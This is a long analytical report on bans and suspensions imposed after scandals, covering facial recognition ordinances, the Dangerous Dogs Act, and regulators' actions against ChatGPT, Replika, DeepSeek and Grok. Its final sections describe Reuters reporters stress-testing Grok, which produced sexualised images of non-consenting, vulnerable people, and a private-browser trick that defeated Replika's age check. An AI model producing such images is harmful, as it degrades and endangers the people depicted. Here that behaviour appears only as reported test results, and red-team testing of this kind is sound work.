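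Arrests are a poor measure of whether face searches help, because police may have the wrong person or might have found the right one without the software. A useful study would compare similar crimes investigated with and without face searches and track which cases ended in conviction. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told Milwaukee's commission that the potential benefits were unproven and the risks real. If the benefits turn out to be large, the losses from a permanent ban will grow every year, whereas a four-week suspension would deprive users of the technology only for that time.

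### What three ordinances forbid

The word "ban" covers rather different laws. San Francisco's original text, which the Tenth Amendment Center quotes, barred departments from using "any Face Recognition Technology" or any information obtained from it. Read strictly, this barred departments from using ordinary smartphones with a face lock. In December 2019, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) let departments have devices with a built-in face function if staff could not delete the function and did not use it. The table compares the city's present rules, in the San Francisco Administrative Code, with texts from two other cities. Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Facial Recognition Technology in Boston* (2020) is the bill that two councillors filed there, and the City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use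 of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus* sets rules for the Oregon city's own bureaus.

| | San Francisco (current code) | Boston (as filed, May 2020) | Portland (September 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned conduct | Obtaining, keeping, accessing or using the technology on city software or devices | Obtaining, possessing or using it, or authorising others to | Acquiring, evaluating or using it, or directing others to use it for the city |
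| Results from others | Departments may use results they did not ask for, if they log them | Banned, except evidence about a specific crime | Bureaus may not request or knowingly use them, and must report accidental receipt to the council |
| Other exceptions | Built-in functions that staff do not use | Unlocking devices, a federal law on missing children | Unlocking devices, social media, blurring faces in recordings |
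| Enforcement | Lawsuits, if the city fails to correct a breach within 30 days | Lawsuits by any person, deletion of data, staff discipline | Lawsuits by an injured person, after 30 days to correct |
| End date | None | None | When the city adopts a wider framework on surveillance and privacy |

The rules on face recognition results from outside the department may matter most in practice, because an officer without the software can send a photo to someone who has it. San Francisco currently bans information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", which, read literally, leaves out another agency's system. But the next clause excuses accidental receipt only if the department did not request the information, so the drafters evidently meant to stop officers from asking for it. The final version of Boston's ban explicitly barred officials from asking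 third parties, Connecticut Public (2020) reported. EFF objects even to the use of unsolicited results, and found that 12 of the 17 bans it compared had no exception for evidence about a specific crime.

Enforcement depends on who can sue. Portland requires a person to show injury before suing, which is difficult for someone who does not know that police searched for their face. The Boston bill let anyone sue, the approach EFF favours. The bill also barred illegally obtained results from proceedings before city bodies, though a city ordinance cannot control what evidence a state criminal court admits.

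Portland's ban is the clearest example of a ban that is in effect a moratorium. The city council noted that the technology was improving but that cities had no formal certification process to rely on, and it kept the prohibition in force until there was a broader framework for deciding which uses were appropriate. Supporters of a permanent ban would then have to win the argument again.

### The company moratoria of 2020

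Three large technology companies stopped some sales of facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until Congress passed a national law governing it. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), Amazon had spent the previous two years defending its sales to police against researchers' criticism, saying that users had to obey the law.

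Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft's condition remains unmet. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than many people assumed. In 2023 the company won a contract for a biometric system for Britain's Home Office that included face matching.

These decisions probably did little to reduce the number of searches, since police could still buy from specialist companies such as Clearview. When Milwaukee's police looked for a system of their own, a company called Biometrica offered free use in return for 2.5 million arrest photos, Jannene reported. No outside body enforces a voluntary moratorium either, and the company can end it whenever it likes.

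### Bans in force in 2026

Yu and Wessler wrote in April 2026 that more than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions ban police use of facial recognition altogether. In December 2025, the Security Industry Association counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with any law that specifically addresses the technology, however mild. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 15 states that limited police use by the end of 2024. Few states go as far as the cities, although the ACLU of Maryland says Vermont has a ban.

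About 18 cities had bans on police facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more municipalities passed them in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. By then some places were retreating from bans. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that Virginia repealed its prohibition a year after approving it.

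Campaigners had new successes in 2026, mainly against shops. In May, Syracuse, New York, voted unanimously to ban businesses from using biometric surveillance because lawmakers wanted to get ahead of the technology (WRVO, *Syracuse lawmakers vote unanimously to ban use of biometric technology by businesses*, 2026). Eight days later, Erie County, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from using facial recognition in response to a disclosure about the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*, 2026). Portland had already prohibited business use in 2020, with damages of at least $1,000 for each day of a violation (City of Portland, *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*).

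Milwaukee's police adopted a voluntary moratorium on facial recognition in February, the day after residents spent more than three hours criticising their use of it. The department still considered it useful for finding violent criminals but said public trust was "far more valuable". In September, five members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants to states conditional on matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

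## The case against banning straight after a scandal

Critics think the weeks after a scandal are a bad time to decide anything lasting. Officials still know little about what went wrong, voters are frightened, and a politician who asks for more time risks looking indifferent to the victims. Supporters of suspension see the same weeks as an opportunity, because the public is paying attention and the company has a reason to negotiate. The critics' objection is to the timing, so people who favour strict regulation can share it.

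### How an alarm grows

The best-known account of the problem is *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999). It begins with the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. After a week of news about a plane crash, flying seems more dangerous, although the odds of a crash have barely changed.

Other people's reactions then strengthen the impression. Someone who knows little about a danger hears her neighbours worrying, assumes they have a reason, and passes the warning on. The next listener hears one more worried person, although nobody has learned anything new. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the alarm repeat it or keep quiet to win approval. An availability cascade combines the two. More talk makes the danger easier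 to recall, and the doubters' silence makes agreement look wider than it is.

Campaigners, companies, journalists and officials sometimes set off a cascade on purpose, for selfish or unselfish reasons. Elected politicians then face a demand that looks nearly unanimous, and they compete to meet it.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway at Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood later grew around the site. After the canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers reported residents' fears of burns and undrinkable water. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, which the US Environmental Protection Agency did not consider threatening. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door to organise protests and decided to take two coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news.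 In August 1978 New York's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close re-election race, agreed to move 239 families.

A study leaked in 1980 reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. President Carter ordered 700 more families relocated, and Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 it had spent or committed $13.6 billion on them. Reviewers later rejected the chromosome study. The EPA took 6,000 samples in 1982 and found no evidence of contamination, and Kuran and Sunstein thought no one had proved that the canal ever put anyone at significant risk.

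This illustrates a cascade well, but it can't show how often cascades mislead. Kuran and Sunstein picked three cases they considered false alarms, and they admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' availability heuristic. They also concede that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems people have long ignored. A justified alarm and a false one may look much the same to the people caught up in them, so a minister who notices a cascade learns only that the strength of public feeling is weak evidence about the danger.

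### Overreaction by mistake and on purpose

In *Policy overreaction* (2012), the political scientist Moshe Maor tried to say what makes a response excessive. He started from the finding that many people are overconfident and trust their intuitions too much, which can lead them to do "too much" or to act "too soon". He classified cases by whether the event was good or bad and whether officials overestimated the information they had or judged it accurately. A government can therefore overreact to good news, and it can overreact even when it judges its information accurately.

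*Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without benefits to offset them. The costs and benefits may each be objective or merely perceived, so two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a government overreacted. Speed alone doesn't make a ban an overreaction under this definition, because a ban imposed overnight could have benefits well above its costs.

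Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, added that leaders may overreact intentionally, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. The remedies Kuran and Sunstein proposed were a public database of scientific information about risks, more peer review and cost-benefit analysis, and better protection of civil servants from public pressure. A database could correct a minister who has misjudged a danger, but it would do little to stop one who knows the danger is small and wants to be seen acting.

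### Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act

British critics of hasty laws usually cite the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Lawson (2019), in *Dogs and the Criminology of Control*, mentions a count of 35 editorials in the Telegraph newspapers between 1991 and 1998 that held up the Act as the epitome of bad regulation. Lawson worked for the RSPCA, an animal charity that now opposes the Act's ban on particular breeds, but much of her account rests on parliamentary records and the minister's memoirs.

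On 8 May 1991 two pit bull terriers left a man with severe facial injuries. Another pit bull attacked its owners' two-year-old grandchild, and on 18 May a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford. Three days later the prime minister, John Major, announced that imports of fighting dogs would end at midnight, according to the John Major Archive. The next day the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised to ban breeding and owning them, according to Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary debates. The House of Commons passed the bill in a single day, 10 June. Most of the Dangerous Dogs Act took effect on 12 August, and possessing a banned dog became an offence on 30 November, according to *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025).

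Politicians were competing to respond even before the Bradford attack. On 14 May an opposition MP had proposed a motion, *Control Of Dangerous Breeds Of Dogs* (Lewis, 1991), calling for all pit bulls and Japanese tosas, another fighting breed, to be destroyed. The government had previously rejected the idea. Lawson reports that in 1989 a Home Office minister called a breed ban "manifest nonsense" and pointed out that dogs of many breeds could be dangerous.

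The attacks of early 1991 supported him. A lurcher, a collie and a pair of rottweilers had each seriously injured a child, and an alsatian had killed its owner in Manchester, according to an MP's list in Hansard for 23 May. The Act banned none of these breeds. Baker said rottweilers were different because people had not bred them to fight. In his memoirs, which Lawson quotes, he gave a less flattering reason, his fear that restricting alsatians and rottweilers would infuriate "the 'green welly' brigade", meaning well-off country people. He knew that alsatians and other ordinary pets caused most reported attacks, though he thought pit bulls inflicted far worse injuries.

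The pit bull was also hard to define, since it is a crossbreed. The bill covered "any dog of the type known as the pit bull terrier", and anyone accused had to prove that their dog was not one, as Baker explained on 10 June (Hansard). Owners could keep a banned dog if they had it neutered, insured it and muzzled it in public. Parliament amended the Act in 1997 and 2014, and in 2008 the High Court described it as "a notoriously ill-conceived statute".

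*Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (Lodge and Hood, 2002) compares dog laws across western Europe. It finds that even one bite can confront a government with a "forced choice", in which doing nothing is no longer politically possible. Institutions still influence which response the government chooses. In Lawson's summary of their view, ministers pick measures that fit their existing programme rather than simply following public opinion. That helps explain why the Conservatives rejected a national register of dogs, which opinion polls also favoured. Lawson doubts that the theory is a sufficient explanation, since similar attacks in earlier years had not led to anything so drastic.

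Part of the Act was less hasty than its reputation suggests. Its new offence of letting a dog of any breed be dangerously out of control in public came from a government consultation on dog control in 1990. Critics attack the breed ban instead, though Baker told MPs that the RSPCA, the Kennel Club and the British Veterinary Association all wanted pit bulls gone.

### What happened to dog bites

The Act did not produce an obvious fall in injuries. At one urban emergency department, bites by dogs, people and other mammals accounted for 1.2 per cent of visits before the Act and 1.23 per cent two years later. Dogs caused nearly three-quarters of the bites in both periods. This is a small sample from one department, but a large effect would probably have been visible.

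Tulloch, Owczarczak-Garstecka and colleagues (2021) found that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 6.34 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 14.99 in 2018. Adults accounted for the whole increase, while the rate among children stayed roughly level. These figures can't show whether the ban worked, because they begin seven years after the 1991 Dangerous Dogs Act and don't record breeds. The ban may have had no effect, or it may have prevented an even larger rise, though critics often treat the figures as proof that it failed.

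A committee of MPs found insufficient evidence for the government's claim that the dog breed ban was essential to public safety (UK Parliament, *Changing the dog breed ban is desirable, achievable, and would better protect*, 2018).

Denmark's ban on thirteen dog breeds in June 2010 offers a better test. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,622 bites treated at a hospital in Odense between 2002 and 2015. Bites fell by 15 per cent from the years before the ban to the years after it. Most of that fall was in private places, although the muzzle and lead rules, which should have worked at once, applied only in public. When Nilson and colleagues used the trend before the ban to predict what would have happened without it, they found no significant change from that prediction.

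Nilson and colleagues estimated that bites in private places fell by 7.5 per cent, but the uncertainty ranged from a 49 per cent fall to a 56 per cent rise. The study therefore gives good reason not to trust the simple comparison, but it is only weak evidence that the ban did nothing. Most earlier studies in other countries also found little effect, though Nilson and colleagues acknowledge that a few reported an effect.

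### Three separate complaints

Critics of the Dangerous Dogs Act tend to say that it targeted the wrong dogs, cost too much and distracted from better laws. Each of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Critics who argue that a ban targets the wrong risk need to know how much of the harm the banned thing causes, and how much it causes relative to its numbers. An MP told Baker that pit bulls carried out 111 of the 465 serious dog attacks recorded in London in the year before the ban. Even eliminating pit bulls would have left about three-quarters of those attacks. But nobody had a reliable count of how many London dogs were pit bulls, so critics couldn't tell how dangerous each one was. If one dog in fifty was a pit bull, each was about fifteen times as likely as another dog to attack someone seriously, but if one in five was, each was only about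 25 per cent more likely to.

The same gap affects a later figure that critics quote. The RSPCA counted 30 deaths in dog-related incidents between 1991 and 2016, of which 21 involved types that the law did not prohibit, according to Police Professional's *Dangerous dogs*. The other nine deaths are a lot for types that were supposed to be disappearing. Those dogs may have been unusually dangerous, officials may have enforced the ban badly, or both.

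The location of bites is stronger evidence of poor targeting. Tulloch and colleagues found that, among patients for whom English hospitals recorded where the bite happened, 80 per cent of adults and 91 per cent of children were bitten at home. Muzzles and leads in the street do not prevent those bites.

Whether a ban does more harm than good depends on what would have happened without it, as well as on the ban's downsides, which include enforcement spending, lost benefits and any new risk it creates. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, argued that every precaution creates some hazard, and critics of nuclear closures make this point about deaths from the fuels that replaced reactors. A ban can also affect people it was not meant for, as the US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 did.

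Britain's most recent breed ban began in February 2024, when the government extended the Act to a fifth type, the XL Bully. Police chiefs expected kennelling and veterinary bills alone to exceed £25 million in a year, a 500 per cent increase, according to *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*, a report by the Animal Sentience Committee, an official advisory body on animal welfare. If officials were willing to spend, for illustration, £2 million to prevent one death, the ban would have to prevent between twelve and thirteen deaths a year to justify that bill, or fewer if it also prevented many injuries. According to BBC News' *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs*, official statistics recorded seven deaths from dog attacks in England and Wales in 2023–24, although that count was incomplete. The bill should shrink as the remaining dogs die, so a fair calculation would cover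 at least a decade.

The claim that bans crowd out better rules is the hardest to prove. Critics have to identify a better rule that was likely to pass, then show that it lost time, money or support because of the ban. Dog registration doesn't meet that test for 1991, because the government had already rejected it in 1989. The Act that banned certain breeds also created an offence covering all breeds, so the scandal led Parliament to pass a broader rule as well as the ban.

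The Animal Sentience Committee also thought that the money spent enforcing the XL Bully ban might have done more good elsewhere. It criticised the government for letting a taskforce on responsible dog ownership stagnate for several years. The taskforce grew out of research published in December 2021, well before the ban, so the ban may have made the neglect worse but probably did not start it.

### The harm done by waiting

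Delay harms people too. When Baker announced the ban, Roy Hattersley, for the opposition, told him that there were about ten serious dog attacks a month and that the government had voted down comprehensive proposals in March 1990. At that rate, about 140 people suffered serious attacks between the vote and the announcement. It is unknown how many of them the proposals would have protected, but a critic who counts the harm from acting too early has to count these attacks as well.

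Waiting can also make the eventual ban more harmful. The environment department, Defra, first estimated that Britain had 10,000 XL Bullies, but owners had registered more than 50,000 by the time the policy took effect. The Animal Sentience Committee concluded that the delay had increased the suffering the ban caused to dogs. This is another example of the Collingridge dilemma. In *A year on since the XL Bully ban*, the government's chief vet, Middlemiss (2025), defended the measure as an urgent response to a rise in fatal attacks.

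Other scholars question whether experts should have so much control over the decision. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* that expert cost-benefit analysis hides disputes about values. The XL Bully ban involves such a dispute, since bite data cannot settle how much suffering among dogs is acceptable to prevent one child's death. The reply is weaker against critics who only want better facts, because people with different values still need to know whether a ban prevents bites.

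*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares government responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and finds that they vary widely and are not always hasty. Britain's dog laws vary too. After two widely reported deaths in the 1970s, both involving guard dogs, Parliament passed the Guard Dogs Act 1975, which regulated how people kept such dogs without restricting any breed. So a shocking event does not make a bad ban inevitable, and Kuran and Sunstein's theory needs to explain the calm responses too.

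### What critics would do instead

One alternative is to give a regulator standing powers before a scandal, with thresholds at which it must use them. A dog law might require muzzles for any breed whose rate of serious attacks stayed above a set level for two years. The threshold would have applied equally to alsatians and pit bulls, whatever their owners' politics. Baker had no suitable power in 1991 because the law on dangerous wild animals excluded dogs. His Act then let ministers extend the ban to other fighting breeds by order, but set no threshold for doing so.

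Thresholds need data, but Britain does not require dog bites to be reported, and its official figures do not give deaths by breed. The people setting a threshold also have to anticipate the harm, which is easier for dog bites than for a new chatbot. Someone writing rules for chatbots in 2020 might well have set limits on data breaches and false statements but overlooked faked nude images.

Critics also want an investigation before any permanent rules. The Animal Sentience Committee backed an inquest-like inquiry into dog bites that would record the dog's breed, its training and what happened just before the attack. Investigators could photograph and measure the dog and take its DNA, which they often fail to do now even when police have killed it at the scene. A government can impose a temporary measure during the inquiry. Britain could have kept the import ban of May 1991 and required muzzles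 for a year before deciding whether to destroy any dogs.

The third option is a negotiated pause, in which a regulator persuades a company to stop voluntarily while the two work out conditions. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta's handling of personal data for the whole EU, got the company to pause its plan to train AI models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. During the pause, the Commission requested a formal opinion on AI training from the EU's data protection board, which adopted one that December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way for users to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter the models' output. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) judged that the new conditions were very different from the original plan.

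The Irish regulator had to put more pressure on X. In August 2024 it made an urgent application to the High Court to stop the company from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X undertook to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. No lead regulator in the EU had used such powers over AI before. Both companies kept their social networks running throughout, so users kept the service while the regulator obtained changes, whereas users in Italy had lost access to ChatGPT during its suspension.

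But these pauses are an imperfect model for a government facing a scandal. They depend on the regulator's courts having jurisdiction over the company. A Cross-Border Data Forum article points out that a private agreement also sets no legal precedent for other companies. It credits Italy's ban with changes to ChatGPT within weeks that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. Meta and the regulator could negotiate for eleven months because Meta had agreed not to start training in the meantime. But people were already using Grok's image generation for abuse, and talks without a pause would have let it continue.

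## Whether suspended chatbots came back safer

Since 2023, governments have acted against four well-known chatbots after a scandal or a warning about their risks. Italy suspended Replika and ChatGPT, Italy and South Korea intervened against DeepSeek, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok. In most cases the company changed something. It is much less clear whether the changes made anyone safer, because officials usually confirmed that a measure existed but rarely tested how well it worked.

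### ChatGPT in Italy

The data breach of March 2023 was only one reason for Italy's order. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, also mention months of heavy media coverage of ChatGPT, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) cites the Garante's concerns about unlawful data collection and the lack of an age check. The Garante's president issued the order alone on 30 March, using an urgent procedure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. The order restricted only the processing of Italians' data, but ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI itself took it offline in Italy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023).

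On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and its managers spoke to the regulator's board by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. The Garante set out nine conditions on 11 April.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data | 30 April | Informs people but leaves the training as it was |
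| Show users the notice when they register or first return | 30 April | People can click past it |
| Let people object to its use of data about them from other sources | 30 April | They have to learn that the tool exists |
| Let people correct false statements about themselves | 30 April | OpenAI could delete the data instead if correction was technically impossible |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | OpenAI could choose a basis that needs no consent |
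| Let users opt out of such training | 30 April | Training continues unless the user acts |
| Add an age gate | 30 April | Relies on the age a user enters |
| Introduce real age verification | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | Due after ChatGPT's return |
| Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet | 15 May | Due after ChatGPT's return |

Most of these conditions gave people either information or a right they had to exercise themselves. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), OpenAI's new information page addressed people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data might be in its training material. Such people had little reason to visit OpenAI's website. The campaign was supposed to reach them, but it was not due until seventeen days after ChatGPT came back.

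The change of legal basis was the least visible change but could have had the largest effect. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of several legal grounds to process personal data. The Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest, which allows a company to process data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's rights. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, so it only had to let users opt out. If it had chosen consent, it could have trained only on the conversations of users who agreed.

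ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the main deadline. The Garante acknowledged "steps forward" and continued its investigation, which ended in a €15 million fine that a court later annulled.

### What was left of the Italian conditions by 2026

The GDPR requires companies to explain how they use personal data, and to let people object when the legal basis for that use is legitimate interest. Even without the Garante's order, OpenAI would break the law if it withdrew the notice or the opt-outs from European users. This makes the measures durable, but it also means the suspension mainly forced OpenAI to do what the law already required.

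Protection for children has changed more. In June 2026 OpenAI told Law360 that its safeguards for minors included software that estimates a user's age (*Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*). In August the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for minors, according to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026). Age estimation is probably a stronger safeguard than the 2023 gate because a child can't defeat it simply by typing a false birth date.

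Italy deserves little of the credit for the tool and the teen version, which came when American states were suing OpenAI and writing their own rules, including a California law on how minors use companion chatbots. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 alleges that ChatGPT collected personal information from children under 13 without verifying their age, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). If that is right, the problem that Italy told OpenAI to start solving by September 2023 continued in the United States, where the Garante had no power.

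The earlier changes are easier to attribute to Italy. It was the first Western country to suspend ChatGPT, and within weeks OpenAI introduced measures that closely match the Garante's list. Other European regulators would probably have asked for similar measures, since they soon set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so the suspension may have brought forward changes that could have come without it. It is hard to know how much sooner they came, although Ireland's talks with Meta took eleven months.

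### Replika's age check after two years

Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. The Garante suspended it on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before acting against ChatGPT, and cited specific risks to children, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Luka, the American company that runs Replika, had declared that minors could not use it, but the Garante found that Luka had no means of keeping them out, either at registration or during use.

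Luka later added an age check. The Garante continued its investigation and fined the company €5 million on 10 April 2025, after technical assessments found that the check was still deficient in several respects. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, users could bypass a cooling-off period by opening a private browser window. The period was presumably meant to stop a child who had just been rejected from trying again with an earlier birth date, but a private window keeps no record of the first attempt.

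Replika was still somewhat safer than before the suspension, because even a poor age check turns away some children. But a child determined to lie about their age may also find that a private browser window gets around the check. Nobody has published a count of children on the service before and after the suspension, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The Garante deserves credit for going back to test the product. If it had only checked that Replika had an age check, it would have recorded the problem as fixed. But the test came late, and more than two years after the suspension the Garante was again ordering Luka to improve its age verification and privacy policy. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's language model, according to Insurance Journal.

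### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had millions of downloads within days of its app's worldwide release in January 2025. Italy and South Korea both worried about how the company handled users' data, but they responded differently.

The Garante asked DeepSeek for information and received a reply on 30 January. The two companies behind the chatbot wrote that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Garante found the answer completely inadequate, so it banned the companies from processing Italian users' data the same day and opened an investigation. It reasoned in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) that the companies plainly offered their service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. It also noted that people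 who had registered earlier could still log in.

The Garante does not appear to have lifted the order, but the order had a limited practical effect. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority (AGCM) described DeepSeek's website as accessible from Italy, so Italians could still use the chatbot through a browser almost eleven months after the privacy authority had banned it from handling their data. The app was missing from Italian stores because DeepSeek had withdrawn it voluntarily after 29 January (AGCM, 2025).

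The DeepSeek case is evidence against the theory that a suspension makes a developer negotiate. DeepSeek had no offices outside China, offered its chatbot free and paid for no advertising in Italy. Losing Italian app downloads probably cost it very little money, and the Garante had no local subsidiary to pursue.

But DeepSeek did negotiate with AGCM, which opened a case in April 2025 because it thought the company gave users too little warning about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots produce. DeepSeek submitted written commitments in September, attended a hearing the next day and twice revised its offer. On 16 December, AGCM made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

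DeepSeek previously warned users, in English, that answers were "for reference only". The company agreed to display a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box to always check the answers. It also promised a similar warning on the registration page, another inside answers on medical, legal and financial subjects, and a full Italian translation of its terms. It had 90 days to make these changes. Breaking the commitments could lead to a fine of up to €10 million, and repeated breaches to a suspension of business for up to 30 days.

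AGCM may have succeeded because it asked for less. Adding a warning is easy, whereas satisfying the Garante could have required DeepSeek to change how it stores and transfers data. The company also promised to reduce hallucinations through better training data and other technical work, but the decision set no measurable target for this. Italy ended up with clearer warnings about false answers, but none of the commitments concerned personal data, the issue that had led the Garante to act.

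South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer line. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service, and the company stopped new downloads from 15 February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) calls the suspension "self-imposed". The company did agree to it, but after the regulator had started an inquiry.

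On 24 April, the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had transferred the text of users' prompts to another company, Volcano. It recommended that DeepSeek delete that text immediately, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The recommendations would have the same legal effect as a formal order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. A PIPC official said the company could then decide for itself when to resume downloads.

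Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version. Press accounts differ on how much it conceded. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had partially accepted the recommendations, while Lee reported that it had sent the PIPC a formal notice of acceptance.

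South Korea obtained more relevant changes than Italy did. The demand to delete prompts addressed a transfer that investigators had found, and a local representative gives the PIPC someone to contact next time. The PIPC also required DeepSeek to report on its progress within 60 days and planned to check on it at least twice after its return, according to Asia Business Daily.

Deletion is difficult for outsiders to confirm, though, since a company can delete one copy of a file and keep another. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The PIPC issued that finding during the final review of a competition for the year's best examples of proactive administration. Entering the case in a competition does not provide independent confirmation of the deletion.

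Italy and South Korea differed in too many ways for their results to show that a softer approach works better. South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially, and the company may have learned from its first encounter in Italy two weeks earlier. The comparison still suggests that a regulator with little power over a foreign company can gain more from a small request the company accepts than from a broad order it ignores.

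### The three Grok blocks

Press accounts disagree about when Indonesia let Grok back. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access by the weekend. But that same day, Indonesia's communications minister said she was still waiting for X to comply. Her statement is better evidence, and it fits later reports that Indonesia restored access after about three weeks.

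The Philippine and Malaysian dates are clearer. The Philippine block lasted five days, from 16 to 21 January, and the Malaysian block lasted twelve, from 11 to 23 January.

All three governments relied on assurances from X, but the Philippines made the strongest statement about verification. Two agencies led a technical assessment, and Renato Paraiso, a senior official at the country's cybercrime centre, said officials had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied. ContentAsia's account does not give the number of test prompts or the failure rate, so it is unclear whether the officials tried the sort of requests an abuser would make.

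### Reuters' tests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok with fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked it to put the people in the photos in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that those people had not consented. The Irish Examiner carried the results in *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One London reporter described a male colleague as shy, then added that he had suffered abuse as a child. Grok generated images of him in a bikini, and continued after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

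In the second round, on 27–28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67 per cent. The drop may mean xAI had improved its filters, but the samples are small. If Grok had been no different, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' questions about what they had changed between the rounds.

Of the 24 prompts that failed across the two rounds, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no response, returned a generic error or produced a picture of somebody else. An abuser who received an error message would probably try again.

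Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. So the technology for refusing such requests already existed, and xAI's competitors were using it although no government had suspended them over this kind of image. Officials could have pointed to these three products as examples of a remedy, which weakens the idea that they needed the developer's private knowledge to find one.

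One change X made did seem to work. It blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts, and Reuters found that the chatbot's public account no longer produced them in such large numbers. People could still make the images in private conversations with Grok and post them anywhere. An official who monitored only Grok's public posts on X would have seen a large improvement and missed the images made in private.

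These tests can't show whether the Southeast Asian blocks failed. Neither the United States nor Britain had blocked Grok, and X had announced additional restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", without naming the places. Users in Malaysia may have faced much stronger filters than the reporters did. The reporters also did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, and they wrote their prompts to probe for weaknesses, so 82 per cent is not an ordinary user's success rate.

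They do undermine the suggestion that X had fixed Grok everywhere. The second round came after Malaysia and the Philippines had accepted the company's assurances. James Broomhall, a lawyer at a British firm, told Reuters that people who create nonconsensual sexualised images can face prosecution in Britain, yet Grok made such images for a reporter in London. It is uncertain whether a court would have treated those pictures as illegal.

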